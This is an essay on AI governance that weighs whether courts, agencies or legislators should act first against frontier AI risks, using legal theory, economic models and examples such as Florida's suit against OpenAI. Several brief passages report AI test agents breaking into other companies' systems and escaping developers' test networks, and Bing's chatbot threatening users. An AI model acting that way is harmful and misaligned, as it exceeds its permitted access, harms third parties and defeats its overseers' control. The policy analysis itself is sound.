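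Being elected also gives an attorney general less legitimacy than it might seem. Most of OpenAI's staff and users can't vote in Florida. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had not yet won an election for the job when he sued OpenAI, because the governor had appointed him to fill a vacancy in 2025. He then filed the motion to restrict the company's development of new models five weeks before the office was up for election. The timing doesn't make the motion wrong, but elections can reward an attorney general for seeking headlines as well as for good judgement.

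Lawsuits also let the parties influence who decides. Florida sued OpenAI in Highlands County, which has about 100,000 residents. Neither OpenAI nor Florida State University, where the shooting behind part of the case took place, is based there. OpenAI tried to move the case to a federal judge. Campaigners can also choose which state legislatures to lobby, but they need a majority in each house, while a plaintiff has to persuade one judge and then survive an appeal.

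Alexander Bickel, another Yale law professor, studied when judges should decline to decide. In *Foreword*, Bickel (1961) observed that the number of important issues reaching the Supreme Court in any year depended partly on "the accidents of litigation". Chemerinsky, in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium*, recalls that Bickel's book *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962) called judicial review, the power of courts to strike down statutes, a "deviant institution" in a democracy. Bickel recommended the passive virtues, his name for using rules, such as those on who may sue, to avoid ruling on a dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Doctrine of Constitutional Avoidance* explains that this lets a court return an unsettled constitutional question to politics and gives the court time to find the right principle.

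Bickel wanted judges to take up some controversies. The New York Review of Books noted that he wholly admired the Supreme Court's decision to end segregated education. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Least Dangerous Branch*, he thought the Court should lead public opinion, but carefully.

Bickel's argument supports restraint less strongly in the AI cases than in the Supreme Court's constitutional cases. Legislators can't undo a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute, but they can change the statutes and common law that the AI plaintiffs mostly rely on. The Supreme Court also chooses most of its cases, while a trial judge in Highlands County can't refuse one because it is awkward. That judge can still exercise some of the caution Bickel recommends by deciding the claims about children's use of ChatGPT first. A California judge could dismiss the nonprofits' claims because the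 nonprofits had lost no money, without declaring that frontier development is lawful.

Legal Planet's *How Passive Virtues Destroy the Constitution* (2025) argues that judicial restraint lets a lawless president escape accountability, and that refusing to decide is still a choice. This criticism is most persuasive when someone has plainly broken the law, so it is a better reason to rule on the hacking by OpenAI's agents than on whether anyone should build superintelligence. A SCOTUSblog contributor complains instead that Bickel and many of his colleagues "wildly over-estimated" how democratic American government was. That complaint is fair, because every state has two senators whatever its population, and 41 of the 100 senators can hold up most bills under a rule that isn't in the Constitution. Congress may therefore fail to do what most voters want, but a single judge may not do it either.

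### Why the first rule tends to stay

Supporters of acting first reply that legislators can overrule any agency or court decision they dislike, so early action takes nothing away from them. In principle this is true of most AI cases. Rosenberg (2008) notes in *The Hollow Hope* that Congress can rewrite a statute to reject a court's reading of it.

But a bill that overrules a court faces the same obstacles as any other bill. Political scientists call these veto points, stages at which a person or group can stop a bill. In Congress they include committees, the leaders who schedule votes, the 60-vote threshold in the Senate and the president's signature.

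Veto points protect whichever rule is in place. Suppose AI safety rules are scored from 0 to 10 for strictness. A majority of the House wants 6, the senator who casts the 60th vote wants 4, and the president wants 2. Each prefers whichever rule is closer to their own number, a bill needs all three to pass, and Congress lacks the votes to override a veto. If the current rule scores 2, the president will veto anything stricter. But if a court raises the rule to 5, the House majority will block any cut, because every cut moves the rule further from 6. The same politicians would leave either rule in place, so whoever acts first has a large and perhaps lasting advantage.

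An agency's rule can be even harder to repeal if the president supports it, because the president can veto the repeal and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 makes repeal slightly easier by letting the Senate vote to cancel a recent rule without first finding 60 votes to end debate. Congress used the act in 2001 to cancel a workplace-injury rule from the last months of the Clinton presidency, and President Bush signed the repeal. But a president can veto such a repeal too, and the act doesn't cover orders aimed at a single company, which are the kind of decision officials can most easily abuse.

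Congress is more likely to overrule a regulator or court when the decision hurts a powerful party. It froze Brooksley Born's derivatives inquiry within six months, but took nine years to revive the FDA's tobacco rule after the Supreme Court struck it down. This gives some support for acting first against well-connected companies. If an official is wrong to restrict them, they have the means to get a hearing in Congress, while the people at risk from a wrong decision to wait often don't. However, companies may ask for much more than a correction. After cities sued gun makers, Congress gave the industry broad immunity.

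Rosenberg also argues that going to court can weaken the political effort to pass a law. He cites a warning from 1901 by the legal scholar James Bradley Thayer that easy resort to the courts would "dwarf the political capacity of the people". In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to his critics, Rosenberg says that litigation takes scarce money and effort away from campaigning, and that supporters can relax after a victory. He thinks this happened to the abortion-rights movement after *Roe v. Wade* (1973). By the end of 1972, 18 states had liberalised their abortion laws. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who supported abortion rights, later said that the decision had come too soon and cut short a movement that might have built a broader consensus. If campaigners won an order against OpenAI next year, legislators might conclude that the problem no longer needed their attention.

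Rosenberg also rejects the idea that a blocked legislature is a reason to expect more from courts. A decade after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, Southern schools had hardly changed. He credits the later change mainly to two statutes Congress passed in 1964 and 1965, and to officials willing to enforce them. He admits that nobody can rerun history without the ruling, so his account of what would have happened is only plausible.

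Rosenberg's pessimism applies only partly to AI. He was writing about nationwide reforms that extend rights or benefits to large groups, and he accepts that common-law rulings on product safety have had major effects. A judge who wants OpenAI to keep its test agents off the internet needs one company to comply, not thousands of school boards. But states that restrict AI would probably also need some tolerance from the federal government, and President Trump created an AI Litigation Task Force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Rosenberg notes that the side the federal government supports in the Supreme Court has won about 70% of the time, though this may partly be because the government picks strong cases.

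### Three hypothetical orders

Suppose most voters want developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, and a bill requiring it has more than enough sponsors to pass, but a House committee chair refuses to hold a vote. An agency then adopts the bill's text under an older statute. If that statute covers incident reporting, the rule has a fairly good claim to acceptance, because it binds every large developer and the agency is doing what most legislators have publicly said they want. A public comment period would strengthen the claim, as would a clause ending the rule once Congress votes on the subject.

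House members can force a bill out of committee if 218 of them sign a petition, so sponsors who won't sign may support the bill less strongly than they appear to. The agency's claim to legitimacy would also be much weaker if the voters had only told pollsters that government should do more about AI, because the agency would then be choosing the requirement itself.

If an agency orders one company to withdraw a model while two rivals sell models that are just as dangerous, the order may well make the public safer. But the company can reasonably ask why it was singled out, and without an answer it has little reason to see the order as anything other than favouritism. There is a similar danger even with elected legislators, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to pass a law that punishes a named person without trial. A foolish general rule also gives every developer a reason to object, while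 a foolish order against one company may please its competitors.

The conclusion changes if the agency has a relevant reason for starting with this company, such as a break-in that only the company's agents committed. The agency should then publish the reason, let the company answer it, and apply the same test to other developers. In an emergency, the hearing could come a few days after the order. If the agency won't give reasons, a later hearing does little good, because the company won't know what it has to disprove. A court that orders one defendant to repair a proven wrong is in a better position, because the trial has already provided reasons and a hearing.

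Finally, suppose a county judge orders a company to stop a training run that would produce a model for users worldwide. Almost none of those users can vote for the judge or the state's legislators. The county's residents can reply that they never voted for the training run either, and that a dangerous model would put them at risk too. Both complaints are sound, which makes this the hardest of the three cases.

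If the judge has the power to stop a training run, a judge in another county might use the same power to decide that a model's safeguards deceive paying customers and order the company to remove them everywhere. Anyone who would reject that order as one county's attempt to govern the world should also be uneasy about the order to stop the run, even if they are sure that stopping it is wise.

A narrower order would be easier to defend. The judge could stop the run for two weeks because the company had skipped a safety test it had promised, explain the decision in writing and allow an immediate appeal. The company could then restart the run by doing the test, without needing 60 senators to agree. An indefinite ban would have a much weaker claim to legitimacy, even if the judge's reasons were excellent, because the people harmed by it in other states and countries would have no practical way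 to get it changed.

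## The argument from expertise

People who want agencies and courts to wait make two independent claims about knowledge. The first is that officials know too little about frontier models to write good requirements. A judge may have the authority to order a safety test, for example, but still has to know which test to order. The second is that when legislators or developers eventually agree on a requirement, their agreement is evidence that it is the right one.

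### What each institution can learn

Developers know the most about their own models. They have the training records, the logs of internal tests, and staff who use experimental versions long before outsiders see them. But they can miss things, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when their models broke into other companies' systems. A developer also knows little about its rivals' unreleased models.

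An agency can compare several companies. With the right powers, it can demand documents, test models and use what it learns from one developer to question the next. Its main difficulty is hiring people who could earn far more at the companies they would be checking.

Legislators can call almost anyone to testify, but they are generalists who rely on staff and agencies for technical detail. This weakens the first claim as a reason to wait for Congress. Both federal proposals would leave much of the detail to the Commerce Department, so if the department knows too little to write a good rule today, a statute requiring it to write one won't immediately help.

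A court can make witnesses answer questions under oath and order a company to hand over its emails. A judge may therefore learn more about one incident than an agency that depends on voluntary cooperation. But the judge mostly hears from experts the parties pay, learns mainly about one defendant, and then moves on to an unrelated case.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Shavell compared two ways of controlling a dangerous activity: making people pay for the harm they cause, and telling them in advance which precautions to take. He identified four considerations. Liability works well if companies understand a risk better than officials do, because each company can choose the precautions that suit it. It works badly if companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Finally, both systems cost money to run, but the court system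 spends it only after somebody gets hurt.

An example with invented numbers shows why the ability to pay matters. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. The developer could spend $200 million to reduce the chance of the disaster by one in 1,000. That would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the developer can't lose more than the $50 billion it has, so the precaution saves it only $50 million in expected payments, and a company that cared only about money would skip it.

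| Consideration | AI agents break into one company | A model contributes to thousands of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Who understands the risk? | Mostly the developer, which favours liability | Nobody understands it well |
| Could the developer pay? | Usually | No, which favours regulation |
| Might it escape a lawsuit? | Yes, if nobody traces the agents | Yes, especially if a criminal used the model and hid it |
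| What does each system cost? | Lawsuits cost little if break-ins are rare | A regulator must check every large model, but there are few developers |

Shavell concluded that the law should directly restrict activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and companies don't always pay for the harm they cause. That seems right for frontier AI, where lawsuits could deal with most break-ins and regulation could concentrate on disasters that no company could pay for.

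Shavell's argument about knowledge gives courts less support than it first appears to. It favours compensation over injunctions, because a judge who issues an injunction has to choose the precaution, just as a regulator does, and usually has no technical staff. It therefore supports an injunction against a developer only when the right precaution is fairly obvious. Even in an ordinary negligence case, the court has to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, which is the question in the Hand formula.

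### Problems that a trial handles badly

The Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that the essential feature of a trial is that the people it affects can present evidence and reasoned arguments to the person deciding. Trials therefore work badly on what he called polycentric problems, which have many interdependent parts.

One of Fuller's examples was a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the museums can't sensibly argue about one painting at a time. Fuller compared such problems to a spider web. A pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere, and a pull twice as hard may snap some strands and create a different pattern of tension.

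The nonprofits' proposed freeze on five developers is a problem of this kind. A six-month freeze might mostly delay some products, while a three-year freeze might send researchers and investors to companies that the nonprofits didn't sue, including some abroad, and change what chipmakers build. Each version would affect different people, so even if the court could hear more of them, the judge couldn't know who ought to be heard without first knowing what the order would be.

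Fuller also described a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the railway will have to build underpasses along the whole line, and construction accidents might kill more people than the crossings would, but the court never hears about the workers at risk. The Washington judges in the glaucoma case took a similar risk with patients they never heard from.

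But Fuller thought courts could take on some problems of this kind. He wrote that almost all cases have some interdependent parts, and that courts can adjust a rule in later cases if they interpret their earlier decisions flexibly. Bankruptcy judges regularly divide a failed company's assets among creditors whose claims all affect one another. An order to disconnect OpenAI's test network from the internet would be easier, since it would have few effects on anyone else.

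Fuller saw only two suitable methods for problems too interdependent for a trial: management by someone in charge, or agreement among the people involved. An agency can do some of the managing because it can hear from a whole industry and revise its rule, but it has to use that ability. When the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, Americans lost access too. A few days of consultation would probably have revealed this side effect.

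### Building expertise before officials need it

Bullock thinks the federal government should start preparing now. AI might have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country may need strict regulation, which only the federal government has the resources and constitutional position to carry out. Officials can't acquire the necessary expertise in days or even months, so they have to start before they need it. He doubts that states could fill the gap, writing that Illinois's government on its best day has a small fraction of the federal government's capacity "on its worst".

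The June order is good evidence for his argument. According to Bullock, the model's abilities apparently surprised the government, and the head of the bureau that issued the order later said that analysing the risk was another office's job.

That office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models. The June draft of the federal bill would have authorised $100 million a year for it, moved it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't regulate companies, and let it write binding rules. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models without a statute that makes developers cooperate. The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. To evaluate a model well, though, an office needs both access to it and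 staff who know what to look for.

An opponent of waiting can reply that agencies become expert by regulating, so an agency that must be expert first may never get the experience it needs. The National Institutes of Health learned this way with gene splicing, starting with strict guidelines and relaxing them as the evidence came in. A proposed rule also gives companies a strong reason to share what they know, if only to show that the agency is wrong.

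Bullock partly agrees. He thinks the Commerce Department might run a new system badly at first, because its secretary has shown little interest in AI safety, but that the legal framework might still be worth having for later officials to use.

How much an agency learns depends on the rule. If developers have to report every serious incident, the agency learns something from each report. If it blocks a model's release, it may never find out whether the model would have done any harm. The agency also has to be willing to correct its mistakes. The workplace-safety regulator took decades to remove some of the bad standards it adopted in 1971. Learning by regulating is therefore a strong argument for reporting and testing requirements but a weak one for bans.

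### When agreement is evidence

Agreement can be informative even when none of the people agreeing is especially reliable. Suppose five developers each judge whether a safety test works. They decide independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five developers are right. So the majority is right about 84% of the time, although no single developer is right more than 70% of the time. If the test was initially as likely to work as not, a unanimous answer is right about 99% of the time.

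These results hold only if the developers reach their conclusions independently. If all five rely on one published study that has a 70% chance of being right, they will always agree, but they will be right only 70% of the time, no more often than one developer alone. Real developers are partly independent. They run their own experiments, but they also read the same papers, use many of the same tests and hire one another's staff.

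A bias that developers share is a worse problem than reliance on the same source. If the bias makes each developer right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, so consulting more developers makes the majority's answer less reliable.

A conflict of interest can make developers' agreement almost worthless as evidence, even if they understand the question perfectly. Suppose a weak rule, such as publishing a safety framework of any quality, has a 50% chance of being good enough. If it is good enough, the developers will all accept it 95% of the time. If it isn't, they will still all accept it 90% of the time, because it requires little of them and might prevent something stricter. Their acceptance therefore raises the chance that the rule is good enough from 50% to only 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%, so an agency that waited years for this consensus would learn almost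 nothing from it.

A company's support for a rule is better evidence of what it believes when the rule would cost it money. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block models that fail its tests could delay Anthropic's own products, so it is stronger evidence than support for a transparency rule would be. But a large developer may welcome an expensive rule if smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply.

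Agreement among legislators has a different weakness, because they bargain. In the June draft, Jay Obernolte accepted more federal regulation than he had wanted, and Lori Trahan accepted broad preemption of state laws. Bullock called it a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". A deal like this can settle a dispute fairly, but it doesn't mean that both legislators independently judged the whole bill to be right.

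Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that academic AI research, to which regulators might look for a more independent opinion, has close ties to industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. The paper also cites research in which a large majority of the computer-science academics examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. These ties don't make anyone's findings false, but when a company and the academics it has funded agree, a regulator shouldn't count them as two fully independent sources.

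Expert agreement also can't settle every question. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that AI policy is so complex and contested that public deliberation suits it better than a purely technical approach. Even if researchers all agreed that delaying a model for six months would reduce a risk by 1%, a regulator would still have to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

### How much evidence policy needs

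In September 2024, the month Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of the risks. A major law based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

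Bommasani and colleagues recommended studying marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find online, restricting it prevents little harm. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it tested whether weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted experts to plan in advance which policy responses should follow particular capabilities or harms. People who disagree about whether AI will soon enable large cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if it does.

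Casper and colleagues answered in February 2025 that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and some disasters come after a long run of success, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission after nine successful ones.

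Casper and colleagues mainly propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a release. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think uncertainty is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because registration and reporting produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures and find that, as of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

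Some of this evidence may never exist unless the law requires it, because fear of lawsuits discourages companies from recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about engineers' emails for this reason. One of the 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make it easier to show what is customary in the industry. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted it.

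Bommasani and colleagues could best reply that they never opposed most of this. Their high standard applied only to highly committal policy, and in the same statement they suggested a registry of capable models and called for reports of harm after release. In 2025 many of them went further and recommended that governments require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for Newsom, also counted prediction, modelling and historical experience as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened.

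They could add that process regulation isn't always light. A duty to register a model takes some paperwork, but a duty to let outsiders assess it before release can work much like a temporary ban, delaying the release for months if the assessors are slow. Required documents can also be useless as evidence, as xAI's vague safety framework shows.

Casper and colleagues can reply that a high standard of evidence is of little use if nobody says what would meet it. The 2024 statement set four milestones, including a classification of risks and research on marginal risk, but Casper and colleagues found them so vague that existing work arguably already met them. A company that wanted to delay regulation could always ask for one more study. To show that this tactic is familiar, they printed a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI, and invited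 readers to guess which was which.

The resemblance justifies suspicion, but it doesn't show that the members of Congress were wrong. People also asked for more evidence about gene splicing, and the feared dangers didn't appear. Casper and colleagues also fairly criticised five of the 17 researchers for not disclosing ties to technology companies in the statement. Many of the researchers did list such ties when they wrote about the subject again in 2025. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but the researchers' argument is reasonable on its merits.

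The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and the incidents of 2026 have reduced the disagreement further. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote their statement, the danger of AI agents breaking out of a developer's tests was mostly hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic have since admitted that it happened. An order to isolate test networks and report escapes could now meet even a demanding standard of evidence, but an order to stop building more capable models still couldn't, because it depends on predictions that experts strongly disagree about.

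The US government has done nearly the opposite of what either group recommended. The Commerce Department abandoned its 2024 reporting rule and then restricted two models without publishing its evidence.

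## The argument from speed and the value of waiting

While officials gather evidence about one model, its developer may finish the next. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will be harmful. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people depend on it that changing the technology is slow and expensive.

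Engineers designed the internet's basic protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, as Bommasani and colleagues recount in their 2025 report for California's governor. In 1976 a journal article warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines online. The program copied itself out of control and got into 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and businesses later built on top of them.

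*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve faster than researchers can collect evidence about the risks. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel.

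The 2025 edition warned only that early measures might be ineffective or unnecessary. Entrenchment is a bigger worry, because a useless rule does little damage if officials can drop it next month. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that governments should act on the best evidence they have and revise their controls as more arrives. That advice is sensible only if governments can revise the controls quickly.

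The option value of waiting is economists' term for the benefit of postponing a costly choice until you know more. A developer can wait to release a model and a regulator can wait to restrict it, but while the regulator waits, the developer is free to do something that nobody can undo, such as publishing the model's weights. An argument that society should wait before using a risky technology is therefore often an argument for regulating it early.

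### How long each legal route takes

| Route | Example | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | California's SB 53 | The governor signed it 12 months after vetoing SB 1047 |
| Statute | The federal FRONTIER Act | Sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and Congress had not passed it by early December |
| Agency rule | The FDA's tobacco rule | About a year from proposal to final text, then almost four years in court |
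| Agency rule without prior comment | The November 2026 chip rule | It took effect on the day of publication |
| Company-specific order | The June 2026 order to Anthropic | Officials issued it three days after the models' release, and it applied at once |
| Injunction | *United States v. The Progressive* (1979) | A temporary order on March 9 and a longer one on March 26 |
| Injunction | Florida's motion against OpenAI | No reported ruling about seven weeks after filing |

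Congress sometimes legislates quickly, as it did when it froze the derivatives inquiry within six months. Agency action can take much longer. The dispute over whether the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases from cars lasted from 1999 to 2007.

The *Progressive* case shows how quickly a court can act when a danger is easy to explain. In 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and a judge blocked publication within weeks. But the government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information. An order against one AI company may be just as futile if its competitors' models have the same capabilities.

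The fast routes save time mostly by skipping the stage when outsiders could point out mistakes. This is reasonable in an emergency, but harder to defend when officials have known about a problem for a year and could have published a proposal.

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of slightly over four months, using an 80% success rate. If the length doubles every four months, models will handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year rulemaking, but only about a tenth longer after 18 days, which is how long the June order lasted.

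These figures have serious limits. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the strongest models had reached that length by spring 2026. Xavier notes that leading systems excel at some difficult tasks but fail at apparently simpler ones, and that the OECD could not rule out either a slowdown or an acceleration before 2030. Most importantly for a regulator, a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The trend is a good reason not to write today's test methods into a ten-year rule, but it doesn't show what the rule should require.

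### A simple model of acting now or waiting

Suppose officials must decide whether to restrict a new class of models now or wait a year. The class is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous and officials wait, it causes a loss L during the year with probability q. A fully effective rule would prevent the loss but cost c per year in delayed products and compliance work.

At the end of the year, everyone learns whether the class is dangerous. If it is, officials will want the rule from then on whether or not they adopted it early, so the later costs are the same. If it isn't, a rule they adopted early is unnecessary, but repeal is difficult, so the rule stays for one more year with probability s.

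The expected cost of waiting is p × q × L. Acting now costs c in the first year, plus another c if the class turns out to be harmless and the rule stays anyway. So acting now is better when

p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × s × c

In an example with invented numbers, the class has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the loss would be 100, and the rule costs 10 a year. Waiting has an expected cost of 20 × q. If repeal is certain, acting costs 10, so it has the lower expected cost only when q exceeds 50%. If repeal is impossible, acting costs 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, so q must exceed 90%. The table also shows the results for a loss ten times larger.

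| Loss | Repeal is certain | Repeal has an even chance | Repeal is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Act if q exceeds 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Act if q exceeds 5% | 7% | 9% |

People who disagree about acting early may therefore agree on how likely an accident is but not on how bad it would be. A less burdensome rule lowers the thresholds, just as a larger loss does. If the rule's burden were 1 instead of 10, the thresholds for a loss of 100 would also fall to between 5% and 9%. This helps explain why a duty to report incidents is easier to justify early than a ban on releases.

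But a cheap rule probably won't be fully effective. If it prevented only half of the expected loss, all the thresholds would double.

The model's assumption about how quickly officials drop bad rules is also too optimistic, as the history of the workplace-safety standards shows. If a needless rule were certain to last ten extra years, acting early would be worthwhile only if q exceeded 45%, even with a loss of 1,000. With a loss of 100, it would never be worthwhile.

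The calculation makes an equally optimistic assumption about how quickly officials adopt good rules. Suppose they learn the truth after one year but need two more to pass a statute, and the danger is present in all three years. This delay makes the option to act later worth much less. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold for acting falls to about 2.4% a year if repeal is certain and 3.8% if repeal is impossible, even after counting the cost of the rule in the extra years.

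Nobody knows p or q for a new class of AI models, and an official who wants a particular answer can easily choose numbers that produce it. The model also leaves out some risks of the rule itself. The rule might stop researchers from learning whether the class is dangerous, or drive development to countries it doesn't cover. A court might strike it down and take away some of the agency's other powers. The model also adds up losses without accounting for who bears them or who has the right to decide.

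Whether to wait often depends most on how fast people learn. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action looks better if they learn slowly and a tipping point might come soon.

### How little a quiet year teaches

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume much slower learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology might lead to a disaster. If it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Society learns only by watching, so each year without a disaster makes people slightly more confident that none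 is coming.

A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it after a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, and each sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to stop. At the start, the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and a given sector using the technology can't stop is therefore 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%. The expected loss can still be large because the damage is one to five times the sector's output and continues indefinitely.

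The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and then speed up. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% instead, it takes almost 60. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging and puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

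Their numbers also show how little people learn from a year in which nothing goes wrong. After t years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming is

0.2 × e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−0.05t))

The numerator of that fraction is the chance that a disaster is coming but hasn't happened yet, and the denominator is the total chance of having seen no disaster. One year without a disaster lowers the estimate from 20% to only about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%. A regulator who waits a year to see whether a disaster happens will know little more at the end than at the start, unless someone spends the year testing models.

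In this model, companies bear only part of the damage, so without regulation they adopt the technology too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a government can improve on this by letting the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and making the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. Taxes could help too, but the same tax on every sector can't change the order in which sectors adopt.

This is a good argument for keeping a new technology out of dangerous uses for a while. It is a weaker argument for stopping a training run, because the underlying model is about using a technology, not developing it. The imaginary planner also knows all the probabilities and lifts restrictions at the right time, which real officials often fail to do.

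Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions, which assume that society learns no faster when more sectors use the technology. They admit this assumption may be wrong. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the economist Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that people learn from adoption itself. If they do, faster adoption is generally better. With frontier AI, people seem to learn both from using the technology and from studying it before adoption. OpenAI learned that its test environment was weak by running agents in it, but researchers can also study a finished model without releasing it.

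### A speed limit that changes

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the model, a company learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but it can never scale the technology back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may care too little about harm to others or expect more than its share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or what it wants.

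Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best possible guarantee against the worst case. The regulator caps how far the company can scale up in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The reasoning is roughly that if the company goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets what the regulator would have chosen with the same information. If the company goes more slowly, it has a reason to keep its options open, and its caution leaves society at least as well off.

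A regulator may announce a policy and later prefer to abandon it, and a company that expects this can plan around the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the cap has an advantage here over taxes and more complicated schemes: for technologies with a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers the same guarantee and is one the regulator would always still want to enforce.

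The result supports using agencies rather than courts, because somebody has to keep revising the speed limit. It gives little support to the nonprofits' proposed freeze, since a speed limit lets development continue.

In practice, a regulator would first need an agreed measure of capability. The proof also involves only one company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers as they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule binds all three. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

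Gan's numbers are illustrative rather than predictive, because they come from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and he set the strength of competition to match an assumed racing speed. But they show why an injunction against OpenAI alone might accomplish much less than its supporters hope.

### The case for patience

Dean Ball opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 because he thought it was premature. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that waiting is dangerous only if three things are true. Models would have to jump from causing little harm to causing catastrophes. They would also have to be out of control, because their developers guard them badly, someone publishes them, or a malicious group builds its own. And governments would have to do nothing while this happened, probably over 6 to 18 months.

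Ball found the sudden jump believable but the combination very unlikely. He expected evidence of danger to push the federal government to act and lead to a better law than SB 1047, one aimed at the risks that had appeared. He also disliked the precedent of regulating a new technology because of speculative risks, since he expected many other promising technologies to arrive within the decade.

Ball's list is useful, but an official doesn't have to believe all three things to have a reason to act. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of being true. The chance that all three are true is then 2.7%, so if the loss would be 1,000, the expected loss is 27. In the simple model, a fully effective rule that costs 10 a year can cost at most 20 more than waiting, so acting early would still be better. Ball could reply that 30% is much too high, or that SB 1047 would have been far less effective.

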